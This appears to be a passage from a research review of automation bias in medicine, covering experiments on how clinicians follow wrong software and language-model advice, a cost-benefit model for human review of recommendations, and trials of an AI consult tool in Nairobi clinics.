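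Automation bias is hardest to distinguish from reasonable trust. Suppose a program is right in 95 cases out of 100, and a clinician working alone is right in 85. A clinician who always follows the program makes 5 mistakes instead of 15, but an observer who saw only those 5 would attribute them all to automation bias. Trust becomes unreasonable when the clinician ignores a sign that the program is wrong in a particular case, such as a drug with no indication in the record. We therefore need to know how reliable a system was to judge whether people relied on it too much, and Goddard found that studies rarely reported this.

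### What the reviews found

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) screened 13,821 papers and kept 74 for their review, *Automation bias*. Goddard's thesis describes the review in detail, including the calculation behind the often-quoted finding that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Rosbach and colleagues credit that figure to Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review, but it comes from Goddard's work.

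She pooled four experiments. People who received wrong advice made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), while people without it did so in 172 of 407 (42%). After weighting the studies, she calculated a relative risk of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). In absolute terms, wrong advice added about 12 mistakes per 100 decisions.

The result covers a narrow range of tasks. Three of the experiments tested how doctors read electrocardiograms, and in the fourth, nurses looked for errors in computer-generated and handwritten orders for children's infusions. None tested whether a doctor would accept an unsuitable drug for a patient. The tasks were also hard, since people got 42% of cases wrong without advice. A clinician who knows that a patient has no heart disease might be harder to mislead.

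The reviews also examined who is most at risk, and when:

- **Experience.** Inexperienced people tended to follow wrong advice more often, but they also gained the most from correct advice. In one study, familiarity with a particular system had the opposite effect and made people monitor it less closely. Later work mostly confirms that expertise helps. In *Automation bias in medicine* (2018), a study of electrocardiograms, less expert doctors agreed more with the automated diagnosis. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a mammography experiment that shows the limits of this protection. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 19.8% of cases and the most experienced in only 45.5%.
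- **Workload and time pressure.** Goddard expected both to increase reliance, because they leave less attention for checking, but one study found that harder trials made people look more closely. The disagreement continues. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that overloaded users either defer to a system or stop using it, and that researchers do not know why some people do one and some the other.
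- **Task complexity.** Aviation researchers had mostly linked automation bias to juggling several tasks, but it also appears when people do only one. Lyell and Coiera therefore drew attention to how hard the advice is to verify. They also noted that researchers had no agreed way to measure complexity, which makes studies difficult to compare. In a later prescribing experiment, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found that neither complexity nor interruptions affected the bias.

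The reviews' claim that wrong advice can mislead clinicians has held up better than their explanations of when this happens. But Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies that found little or no automation bias.

### Two ways to count

In the strict measure, the clinician decides each case alone, sees the advice and decides again. Researchers call it a negative consultation when the clinician changes a correct first decision to match wrong advice. The looser measure compares the error rate of people who received wrong advice with that of people who received none.

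Suppose clinicians review 100 patients like the invented one, and the software wrongly suggests a beta blocker for all of them. Before seeing the advice, the clinicians choose a suitable drug for 80 patients and a beta blocker for the other 20. The advice then changes some of their minds:

| | Right after advice | Wrong after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right before advice | 72 | 8 |
| Wrong before advice | 6 | 14 |

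The strict measure gives an automation bias rate of 8 in 100, or 8 in 80 counting only the decisions that were initially right. The looser measure compares total errors, which rise from 20 to 22, a relative risk of 1.1. The advice misled clinicians in eight cases, but a second look at the record led them to correct six of their own mistakes, so the total rose by only two.

The looser measure can also give the larger estimate. Suppose another group of clinicians sees the suggestion on opening the record, before forming an opinion, and chooses a beta blocker for 32 of the 100 patients. That is a relative risk of 1.6 compared with the 20 errors made without advice. The strict measure does not apply here because nobody made a first decision. The strict measure may also underestimate the bias in ordinary practice, since people may be slower to change an answer they have already committed to.

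A third approach is to count how often clinicians' final choices match the wrong advice, which happens in 22 of the 100 cases in the table. This exaggerates the advice's effect, because in 14 of those cases the clinician had already chosen the beta blocker. For this reason, Goddard considers negative consultations the clearest measure.

Four studies reported negative consultations, in which doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one after consulting a program or other source. These made up 6% to 11% of cases. In one study, after doctors used a diagnostic program, 6% of cases changed from right to wrong and 12% changed from wrong to right, so the program helped on balance. In the study that reported 11%, doctors looked up answers in electronic sources they chose themselves. Some of them may have misread a correct source, which is a different mistake from following a wrong recommendation.

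### The pathologists

Rosbach and colleagues applied the strict measure to 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. These estimates affect treatment because some genetic tests are unreliable if a sample contains too few tumor cells. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI program's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half of the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common test.

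In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert moved the estimate across the 25% line to agree with the program. The change was for the better in 29 cases and for the worse in 38, and those 38 give the reported automation bias rate of about 7%. The program still improved the estimates on average. When experts had no time limit, it reduced the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Both results can hold because an estimate can get closer to the truth and still be on the wrong side of the line.

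The 7% figure has two weaknesses. It is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the program was right or the expert's first answer was already wrong, so the rate among cases where an expert could have been misled must be higher. But no group repeated the task without the program, and people give slightly different answers when they estimate the same thing twice, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway.

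Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent. It occurred in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without time pressure. The researchers conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe, because the average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without it. But the errors varied so much that, with only 19 cases in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that experts relied more on the program when hurried. Its estimate had a weight of 0.48 in their answers under time pressure and 0.41 without it, and a second measure of reliance also rose.

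More experienced participants relied on the program less. Participants relied on it more for the assisted estimates they felt most confident about, perhaps because a number on the screen reassures people even when it is wrong. If the same is true of prescribing, a clinician may feel sure about the beta blocker without having checked it.

### Rejecting good advice

The pathologists were also reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first answers, even when the program was right. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access did not get the full benefit of the model, but the scores do not show whether they rejected good answers or failed to ask for them.

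Drug alerts are the most familiar example of rejected advice. Prescribers override most of them, often for good reason, because many warn about a risk that the prescriber already knows or that doesn't matter for the patient. Suppose a prescriber sees 40 alerts a day and 36 are irrelevant. Overriding all 40 is right 90% of the time, but it also means dismissing four useful warnings.

A doctor who dismisses alerts can accept a wrong suggestion for much the same reason. If most alerts are irrelevant and most suggestions are sound, a busy doctor learns to dismiss alerts and approve suggestions without looking closely at either, because both habits save time and usually work. Trust in the software may matter less than what the doctor expects to gain by checking.

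A person can distrust an alert system and still depend on it. Alberdi and colleagues distinguish compliance (acting on a warning) from reliance (taking no action because there was no warning). False alarms can weaken compliance without weakening reliance, since a system that warns about almost everything seems unlikely to miss a real danger. False alarms also take up time. When software marks spots on a mammogram, radiologists try to explain each mark, which can leave less time to search the rest of the image. They may then miss a cancer even though they correctly rejected every false mark.

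A clinician could make both errors in a single prescription. If the invented patient also took fluoxetine, the clinician might accept the software's suggestion of metoprolol and then override an alert about the interaction between the two drugs. Both actions let the clinician finish the prescription, whereas heeding the alert would mean reconsidering the drug.

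## What experiments found when clinicians were given wrong treatment advice

Goddard's pooled estimate came mostly from doctors reading electrocardiograms. Researchers test how wrong advice affects treatment choices by inventing cases, having specialists decide on the best answers, planting errors in the software's advice and counting how often clinicians follow the wrong advice. The earliest experiments, done years before doctors could consult a language model, used simple alerts and simulated recommendations.

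### Early experiments on prescribing

Lyell and colleagues found that complexity and interruptions made no difference to automation bias. They tested 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student worked through nine cases in a simulated prescribing system. Each case gave a short history and a list of three or eight drugs to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. In three cases, an alert correctly warned about the dangerous drug. In another three, an alert falsely warned about a safe drug and none warned about the dangerous one. In the remaining three, the students knew they had no alerts.

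Without alerts, the students missed the dangerous prescription 49% of the time. Correct alerts reduced this to 8%, and faulty ones raised it to 78%. The students also left out the safe drug in 64% of the cases with a false alert, compared with 7% of those without alerts. They could easily have avoided many of these mistakes by checking the standard drug reference in the system. They had been told that alerts were occasionally wrong, that they should always check them, and that they should believe the reference if the two disagreed.

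The main weakness is that the participants were students, and only seven of them had any training in electronic prescribing. They missed about half of the dangerous prescriptions when working alone, so many probably did not know the drugs well enough to challenge an alert. The false alerts also led students to withhold a drug that the patient needed, which is the opposite of the error in the invented case. None of the dangerous prescriptions they missed was for a drug that the patient had no indication for.

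In an experiment published in 2014, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt gave 26 British general practitioners 20 prescribing cases each. For each case, the doctors chose a drug, saw the software's advice and could then change their choice. The advice was wrong in six of the cases. Doctors switched from a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of all cases and from a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%, so their accuracy rose from about 50% to 58%.

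Like the pathologists' 7%, the 5.2% is a share of all decisions, so it understates how often wrong advice misled the doctors. It amounts to about 27 of 520 decisions, but the advice was wrong in only 156. If the doctors started with the right answer in half of those 156, as they did overall, and if all the harmful switches followed wrong advice, they abandoned about a third of their right answers when the advice was wrong.

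On the same assumptions, correct advice fixed about 19% of the prescriptions it applied to, and wrong advice introduced errors into about 17%. The software would have helped on balance unless more than half of its advice was wrong. This is more reassuring about a program's advice as a whole than about its unusual suggestions, because a program can be right 90% of the time overall and still be wrong in most of the cases where it departs from standard practice. These rates are rough because the study had only 26 doctors, and they don't reflect how harmful each mistake would be.

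In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had scored 24 antidepressants for each patient as 0 (poor), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). The clinicians saw 17 cases, 12 of them with recommendations that seemed to come from a machine-learning model but were written by the researchers. In four of those 12, the first drug listed was a poor choice, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

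Clinicians scored an average of 0.36 without a recommendation, 0.30 with a wrong one, and 0.38 with a correct one. The small gain from correct recommendations could be due to chance. Across all the cases with recommendations, the average was again 0.36, although someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 0.67.

A score of 0.36 is hard to interpret. A clinician who picked a merely fair drug every time would have scored 0.5, so these psychiatrists scored lower than that even without bad advice. Either many of them chose poorly, or the five specialists, who all worked in the northeastern United States, had preferences that other competent psychiatrists do not share. If the specialists' preferences were unusual, a lower score would mean that clinicians had moved away from the specialists' opinion, but not necessarily that patients would have done worse.

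The recruitment method is another reason to doubt the results. The researchers recruited participants in two days, mostly through social media, and offered each a $20 gift card. A fifth described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning. These clinicians chose the recommended drug in only 5% of cases, compared with 34% for those who knew nothing about machine learning, and accuracy fell as familiarity rose. Picking at random from 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. Some of these clinicians may have distrusted the models, but others may have just clicked through the survey.

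Clinicians scored lowest, at 0.26, when a wrong recommendation came with an explanation listing the features in the patient's history that had supposedly led to it. They scored 0.30 when a wrong recommendation had no explanation, and the study was too small to distinguish the two results. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can make overreliance worse, but the evidence for this is weak. The explanations clearly failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice.

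### Unsafe doses in intensive care

The developers of the AI Clinician, the sepsis program, also studied how doctors respond to its suggestions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors each completed four practice cases, then chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for 12 patients. For some patients they saw only the record. For others they also saw the doses that doctors had given to similar patients, the program's suggested doses, or the suggested doses with a list of the five measurements that best matched the patient to the program's category.

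The program's suggestions shifted the average fluid dose by 90 ml an hour from what doctors chose with the record alone. With the explanation, the shift was 85 ml an hour. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful or had a positive attitude to AI did not follow the program more closely. Even doctors who doubt a program may change a dose after seeing its suggestion. When asked afterwards how likely they would be to use such a system for sepsis, senior doctors averaged 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and trainees 2.6.

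This advice contained no planted errors, and there was no agreed correct dose to compare it with. The study therefore measures how the advice influenced doses, but cannot show whether the new doses were better or worse. This limitation matters because the AI Clinician sometimes recommended treatments that doctors rarely used.

A later simulation included plainly dangerous advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 physicians in a mock intensive care room with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician examined six patients with sepsis, chose doses, saw a recommendation and chose again. The researchers had written all the recommendations, and two of the six were extreme overdoses or underdoses. One was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient whose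 blood pressure was already high and whose infected heart valves were leaking. The researchers then asked each physician whether they would stop the program if it were about to give the doses automatically.

The physicians would have stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The abstract gives a higher figure of 92% for the unsafe recommendations because it also counts cases where the physician asked for a senior opinion. A senior colleague would probably have rejected the dose, but without that help about 13 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead.

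Festor and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme doses may make physicians look better at stopping unsafe advice than they are. The procedure probably helped too, because the physicians had to examine the patient and commit to a dose before they saw the program's. They also knew that nobody had tested the program on new patients. An ordinary starting dose of a beta blocker would look less alarming, so the 83% is probably too optimistic for the invented case.

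Eye-tracking glasses gave some clues about how the physicians caught the errors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) covers the 19 physicians whose glasses worked properly. These physicians looked at the program's screen more often when the advice was unsafe (an average of 962 fixations, compared with 704). Nearly all of the extra looks went to the recommended doses and not to the explanations beside them, though 19 people are too few to rule out a difference in attention to the explanations. Festor and colleagues also found that physicians looked back at the chart or the monitor no more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

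The physicians seem to have recognized a dangerous dose from what they already knew about the patient. This is efficient when the dose is far outside the usual range. It works less well for a normal dose of a drug the patient has no indication for, because the suggestion itself looks reasonable and the clinician has to check the record to find the error.

### When patients' results contradict the software

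In all these experiments, clinicians made a decision without learning what happened to the patient. In real practice they see the patient again, so bad advice might lose its influence as the results come in. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians (*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, July 2026).

The physicians treated 60 invented patients with a fictitious disease and could give each one a new drug of unproven benefit. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians saw each patient's label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In both experiments, the labels were unrelated to the drug's effect. In the first, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians,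 the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered either way.

At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating is the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| Drug and patient label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, high sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working drug, low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
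| Useless drug, high sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the first experiment, they withheld an effective drug from many patients labeled as having low sensitivity. In the second, they gave a useless drug to most patients labeled as having high sensitivity and concluded that it worked.

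In the second experiment, a typical physician gave the useless drug to 23 or 24 of the 30 patients labeled highly sensitive, and about 16 of those recovered. Six or seven patients in that group went untreated, and four or five of them also recovered. In the low-sensitivity group, the physician treated about 11 patients, and about 8 recovered. Physicians who counted recoveries after treatment would have seen twice as many in the high-sensitivity group because they had treated twice as many patients there, so following the label may have made it seem correct.

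The ratings for the highly sensitive group were close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered. Some physicians may have understood "effectiveness" as the recovery rate and never compared it with the rate among untreated patients. This would help explain why they rated a useless drug so highly, but not why they rated it differently for the two groups, since treated patients in both groups recovered equally often.

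In the first experiment, the physicians also rated the AI's reliability and answered questions about their attitude to AI. Neither the ratings nor the answers predicted how often they gave the drug. Vinas and colleagues suggest that unconscious attitudes may have mattered more, but they did not measure them.

These results matter for non-standard recommendations because clinicians may expect to try one and see how it goes. Suppose a clinic accepts the beta blocker for every patient like the invented one. Most of them will have lower blood pressure at the next visit, partly because the drug lowers it and partly because people often start treatment after an unusually high reading, so some readings would have fallen anyway. The treatment would appear to work, and without similar patients on an ACE inhibitor for comparison, the clinic would not notice a few extra strokes. The physicians in the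 experiment had a much better chance to learn, because they saw a clear result seconds after each decision, but they still did not correct the error.

The task was very artificial. The physicians knew nothing about a patient except the label, so it was reasonable to rely on it at first. Nobody told them whether the AI had been tested, and Vinas and colleagues think most of them probably assumed it had. The participants came from an online survey platform and reported their own profession. In practice, doctors can also read about trials in which someone else has made the comparison, and for blood pressure drugs these trials are a much better guide than their own patients.

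### Wrong advice from a language model

Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias in a 2025 trial called *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to question a language model and judge its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. They could use their usual sources, and consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations was optional. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients.

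Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The group given unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group given planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Participants' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged recommendations and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

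If the planted errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice the average. ChatGPT-4o's age hardly matters here, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and a newer model would, if anything, make similar errors more persuasive.

The trial tested diagnosis, so it does not show how often physicians would accept a wrong drug recommendation. Even with the right diagnosis, a clinician has to decide whether a particular patient should take a beta blocker, and the patient's other conditions may matter more than the diagnosis. The trial also does not show that the course was useless, because all the participants had taken it and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

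A more serious problem with the comparison is that the control group received the model's help in all six cases, while the other group received it without planted errors in only three. Part of the gap could therefore come from losing good advice. If physicians working alone would have scored 73%, the errors only cancelled out the benefit of the good recommendations, but if they would have scored 80%, the errors made them do worse than they would have with no help. The experiments by Lyell and colleagues and by Jacobs and colleagues both included cases without advice, and in both, participants did worse with wrong advice than with none.

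### Whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have this effect. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also stop looking for the right one. If so, the trial measured how misinformation affects doctors rather than automation bias specifically.

To settle the question, researchers would need another group that received the same errors, in the same words, from a person such as a consultant. If that group also scored about 73%, the objection would be right. If it scored 79%, roughly half of the loss would come from believing that the advice came from a machine. A further group given no advice would show how much of the gap came from losing good recommendations.

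None of the experiments described so far makes this comparison cleanly. Nagendran and colleagues showed some intensive care doctors what their peers had prescribed. This changed the fluid dose by 70 ml an hour, compared with 90 ml an hour for the program's advice. The effect of the peers' doses could have been due to chance. The two kinds of advice also differed in form, because doctors saw their peers' doses on a chart but got a single number from the program, which often differed from those doses. The program may have had a larger effect because its suggestion was further from the dose the doctors would have chosen themselves. Nagendran and colleagues also cite an experiment on chest X-rays in which specialists felt more confident when the advice was labelled as coming from AI but were no more accurate.

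In the simulated intensive care room, the nurse could try up to three times to talk physicians out of their decision about an unsafe recommendation, and succeeded only 5% of the time. The nurse spoke only after the physician had made a decision, and a nurse's prepared remarks are a poor substitute for a senior colleague's advice, so this result doesn't show that doctors listen to machines more than to people.

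Vinas and colleagues also had no group whose labels came from a human source. They had earlier run a similar experiment with internet users, without presenting the classification as the work of an AI, and those participants trusted the false labels too. The comparison is not exact, because the participants and the description of the labels both differed, but it suggests that people can keep trusting a false classification without any special faith in AI.

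The best evidence comes from *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), a survey of 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics. Each physician read six invented cases of a possible urinary tract infection and estimated the probability that the patient had one. They then saw a test result and gave a new estimate. Some saw a result from a urine dipstick, which they use all the time, and the others saw one from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's medical history. The researchers told both groups that the test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, so both results deserved the same weight.

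Bayes' rule gives what that weight should be. A positive result is twice as likely in a patient with an infection as in one without (80% against 40%), so it doubles the odds of infection. A negative result is a third as likely (20% against 60%), so it cuts the odds to a third. A physician who starts at a 50% probability of infection should move to 67% after a positive result and to 25% after a negative one. The physicians' answers correspond to about 68% and 23% with the dipstick, which is very close, and to about 65% and 35% with the AI tool.

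On average, physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI result than to the dipstick. Of those who saw the AI result, 34% barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick. Physicians who did use the AI responded to a positive result as strongly as others did to the dipstick, but they gave too little weight to a negative one.

These results count against the idea that doctors find advice more convincing because it comes from AI. But the experiment does not fully answer Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. A dipstick is a familiar chemical test, not a colleague who could be wrong in the same way as a language model. The computer chose the results at random, so they were neither right nor wrong for a particular patient. A yes-or-no result from an invented tool may also persuade people less than a well-written paragraph that gives reasons.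 The work is a discussion paper and has not been peer-reviewed.

The physicians' caution about AI did not protect patients from needless drugs. Those who had planned to prescribe an antibiotic were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds after a negative test if the result came from the AI rather than the dipstick. Distrust could similarly lead clinicians to continue an unneeded beta blocker when software recommends against it, and too much trust could lead them to start one.

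Huang and colleagues also found that physicians counted the same evidence twice. In three further cases, everyone saw both the AI result and a dipstick result. Half of the physicians learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added little or nothing. This half should have changed their estimates by about 7 percentage points less than the other half, but the two groups changed them by almost the same amount. A clinician could make the same mistake with the invented patient if the software suggested another drug because of a high blood pressure reading, and the clinician counted the suggestion and the reading as two separate reasons for treatment.

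Overall, the experiments give little reason to think that doctors are uniquely vulnerable to wrong advice from machines. This makes the term "automation bias" less precise, but the advice is just as dangerous. A faulty program can give the same wrong suggestion in thousands of clinics on the same day, reaching far more people than a mistaken colleague would. Whether the problem is specific to machines matters more for training. If doctors accept wrong advice because they cannot judge the treatment, a course on how AI works will not help them much, and they would gain more from learning when a beta blocker is appropriate.

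### What invented cases cannot show

There is some evidence that doctors' responses to invented cases reflect their real habits. The Danish physicians who prescribed more antibiotics in the survey tended to work in clinics that prescribed more for similar real patients. This supports using invented cases to compare doctors, but it does not show how often a doctor would accept a wrong suggestion in everyday practice.

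In most of the experiments, the advice was wrong between a quarter and half of the time, because researchers need enough errors to analyze. A clinic would soon stop using software that was wrong so often. Clinicians have less reason to check a program that is nearly always right, and Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that people are worse at catching the failures of highly reliable systems. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often doctors accept wrong advice when errors are rare.

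Other differences could make real doctors more careful. Nobody suffers if a participant prescribes the wrong drug to an invented patient, and a participant paid with a gift card may not try as hard as a doctor with a patient in the room. A real patient might also ask why a heart drug is necessary or mention an inhaler that is missing from the record. A pharmacist may question the prescription, and the clinician can reconsider at the next visit. Even the mannequin study, the most realistic of these experiments, did not allow physicians to watch a patient over time or discuss the case with a full team.

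Most of the experiments also needed a predefined correct answer for each case, which makes them poorly suited to studying non-standard advice that may be right. A panel of specialists in the 1970s would have marked a beta blocker for heart failure as wrong and attributed every doctor's decision to follow such advice to automation bias. Only survival data from real patients could have shown that the panel was mistaken, and experiments with invented patients cannot provide that data.

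Researchers cannot ethically plant dangerous advice in the care of real patients, so in such care they have to study errors that software makes on its own. The Swedish study of misread electrocardiograms did this and found that doctors accepted 47% of the false diagnoses. By comparison, 64% of false alerts misled the Australian students, and physicians would have let through 17% of unsafe sepsis doses. The tasks differ too much to explain the gaps, but the Swedish figure comes from real patients. To produce a similar figure for drug suggestions, a health system would have to record what the software suggested, what the clinician knew at the time and what the clinician then prescribed. Someone would also have to check whether each accepted drug was indicated, since patients given an unneeded beta blocker would mostly feel well and have no reason to complain.

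## Whether a clinician should have to approve each recommendation

In the Swedish clinics, a doctor reviewed the software's output for every patient, but the doctors accepted almost half of the false diagnoses. That casts doubt on the usual safeguard, human review, in which a qualified clinician checks each recommendation against the patient's facts and decides before anyone starts, changes or stops a drug. The alternative is to let some or all recommendations take effect without that review.

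### What a clinician can add

The clinician may have information that the software lacks. The invented patient might have migraines, which would favor the beta blocker, or use an inhaler that nobody entered in the record, which would count against it. A clinician can find this out by asking the patient, but loses most of this advantage by only rereading the record the software already used.

Drug harm can also be hard to reverse. Nobody can undo a stroke, and even a needless beta blocker takes time to withdraw safely. A clinician's review usually takes minutes or days. The invented patient can wait a few days for a second drug at almost no risk, but a patient with sepsis can't, so the argument for requiring approval is weaker in intensive care.

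A faulty program repeats its error. Suppose it wrongly suggests a beta blocker for 10,000 patients. If the software acts alone, all 10,000 take the drug. If clinicians must approve each suggestion and reject 60% of them, 4,000 patients take the drug, and the 6,000 rejections could alert someone to the fault, but only if someone counts them. The QRISK2 errors went back seven years, even though doctors made every decision about statins themselves.

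A final argument for requiring approval is that someone must be answerable for the decision. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, an essay on software that classifies bone marrow cells, cites the World Health Organization's principle that the final decision should stay with humans. Gitau leaves open whether the clinician, the developer or the hospital is responsible when a clinician accepts bad advice. A patient harmed by a needless drug should at least get an explanation from a person who could have prevented the harm. But a clinician who has ten seconds for each approval has little chance of preventing harm and still takes the blame. A hospital could instead make a named pharmacist answerable for everything the software does. Accountability is a reason to require review of each recommendation only if the reviewer has enough time and information to reject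 it.

### Weighing a review against its cost

How much these arguments matter depends on a few quantities. Let r be the share of recommendations that are wrong. Reviewers stop a share d of the wrong ones, each of which would have done harm H. On average, then, a review prevents harm of r × d × H. Reviewers also reject a share f of the right recommendations, and each time a patient loses a benefit B. The review itself costs C in time and delay. Review is worth requiring when

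r·d·H > (1 − r)·f·B + C

The values in this example are invented. The benefit of one right recommendation is the unit (B = 1). A wrong recommendation does ten units of harm (H = 10), reviewers reject a tenth of the right recommendations (f = 0.1), and the burden of each review is a tenth of a unit (C = 0.1).

| Wrong recommendations (r) | Share of them stopped (d) | Harm prevented | Cost of review |
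|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 60% | 0.42 | 0.193 |
| 2% | 60% | 0.12 | 0.198 |
| 7% | 20% | 0.14 | 0.193 |

With d at 60%, review is worthwhile when more than about 3.3% of recommendations are wrong. The last row shows the effect of automation bias, which lowers d. The software is wrong as often as in the first row, but clinicians catch fewer of its mistakes, so review is no longer worthwhile. When 7% of recommendations are wrong, d has to exceed about 28% to justify review. The Swedish doctors corrected 53% of the false diagnoses, so review can be worthwhile even when the correction rate is disappointing.

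Review helps because clinicians can tell good recommendations from bad ones, so a high rejection rate alone doesn't show that they are reviewing well. A reviewer who rejected 60% of recommendations at random would stop 60% of the wrong ones but also discard 60% of the right ones, and the cost would rise to 0.658. For this reason, d is of little use without f.

The formula compares review with no review, but a clinic can also switch the software off. Without review, the average net benefit of a recommendation is (1 − r)·B − r·H. With the invented values, this is 0.23 when 7% of recommendations are wrong. It turns negative above about 9%, where patients would be better off without the software unless clinicians review its recommendations.

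### Language-model advice in Nairobi

The best evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. They use a tool called AI Consult, in which GPT-4o reads the record of the visit and comments on it, but the clinical officer makes every decision.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of an early version of the system that gave advice only on request. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%), most often an unsuitable drug. Clinicians adopted this advice fully in 25 cases, partly in 42, and not at all in 48. So d, the share of potentially harmful recommendations that clinicians stopped,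 is about 42%, or 60% if partly adopted advice counts as half stopped.

With the audit's r, the lower d and the other invented values unchanged, review prevents 0.33 in harm and loses 0.19 in benefit. It would no longer be worthwhile if the harm from a wrong recommendation were less than about six times the benefit of a right one. That is quite possible here, because the physicians rated 78 of the 115 as minor concerns and follow-up found no patient who came to harm. In 62% of all visits, the clinicians changed nothing in their notes after reading the advice. The two measures differ slightly, but clinicians seem to have ignored harmful advice no more often than advice in general, so some of the 42% may be inattention rather than judgment.

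Penda then rebuilt the tool to run in the background of every visit. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can skip, and a red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. After an introductory month, clinicians with the tool made 13% fewer treatment errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 18%), or one fewer in every 14 visits.

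Those two figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* warns that such a high starting rate may have inflated the improvement. Pairs of raters agreed only modestly on whether there was a treatment error (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

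Patients whose clinician had the tool did not clearly do better. About a week later, 3.8% of them did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, but the difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients also would not have been much help in catching needless drugs, because those who received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suspect that patients judged the visit by whether they got the medicine they thought they needed.

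A smaller trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 measured outcomes more rigorously and lost track of very few patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. They counted treatment as failed if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, had an unplanned move to higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a wrong prescription or missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool, but not clearly (odds ratio 0.77, 0.55 to 1.08). The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller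 benefit. They estimated that the tool's effect was likely between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

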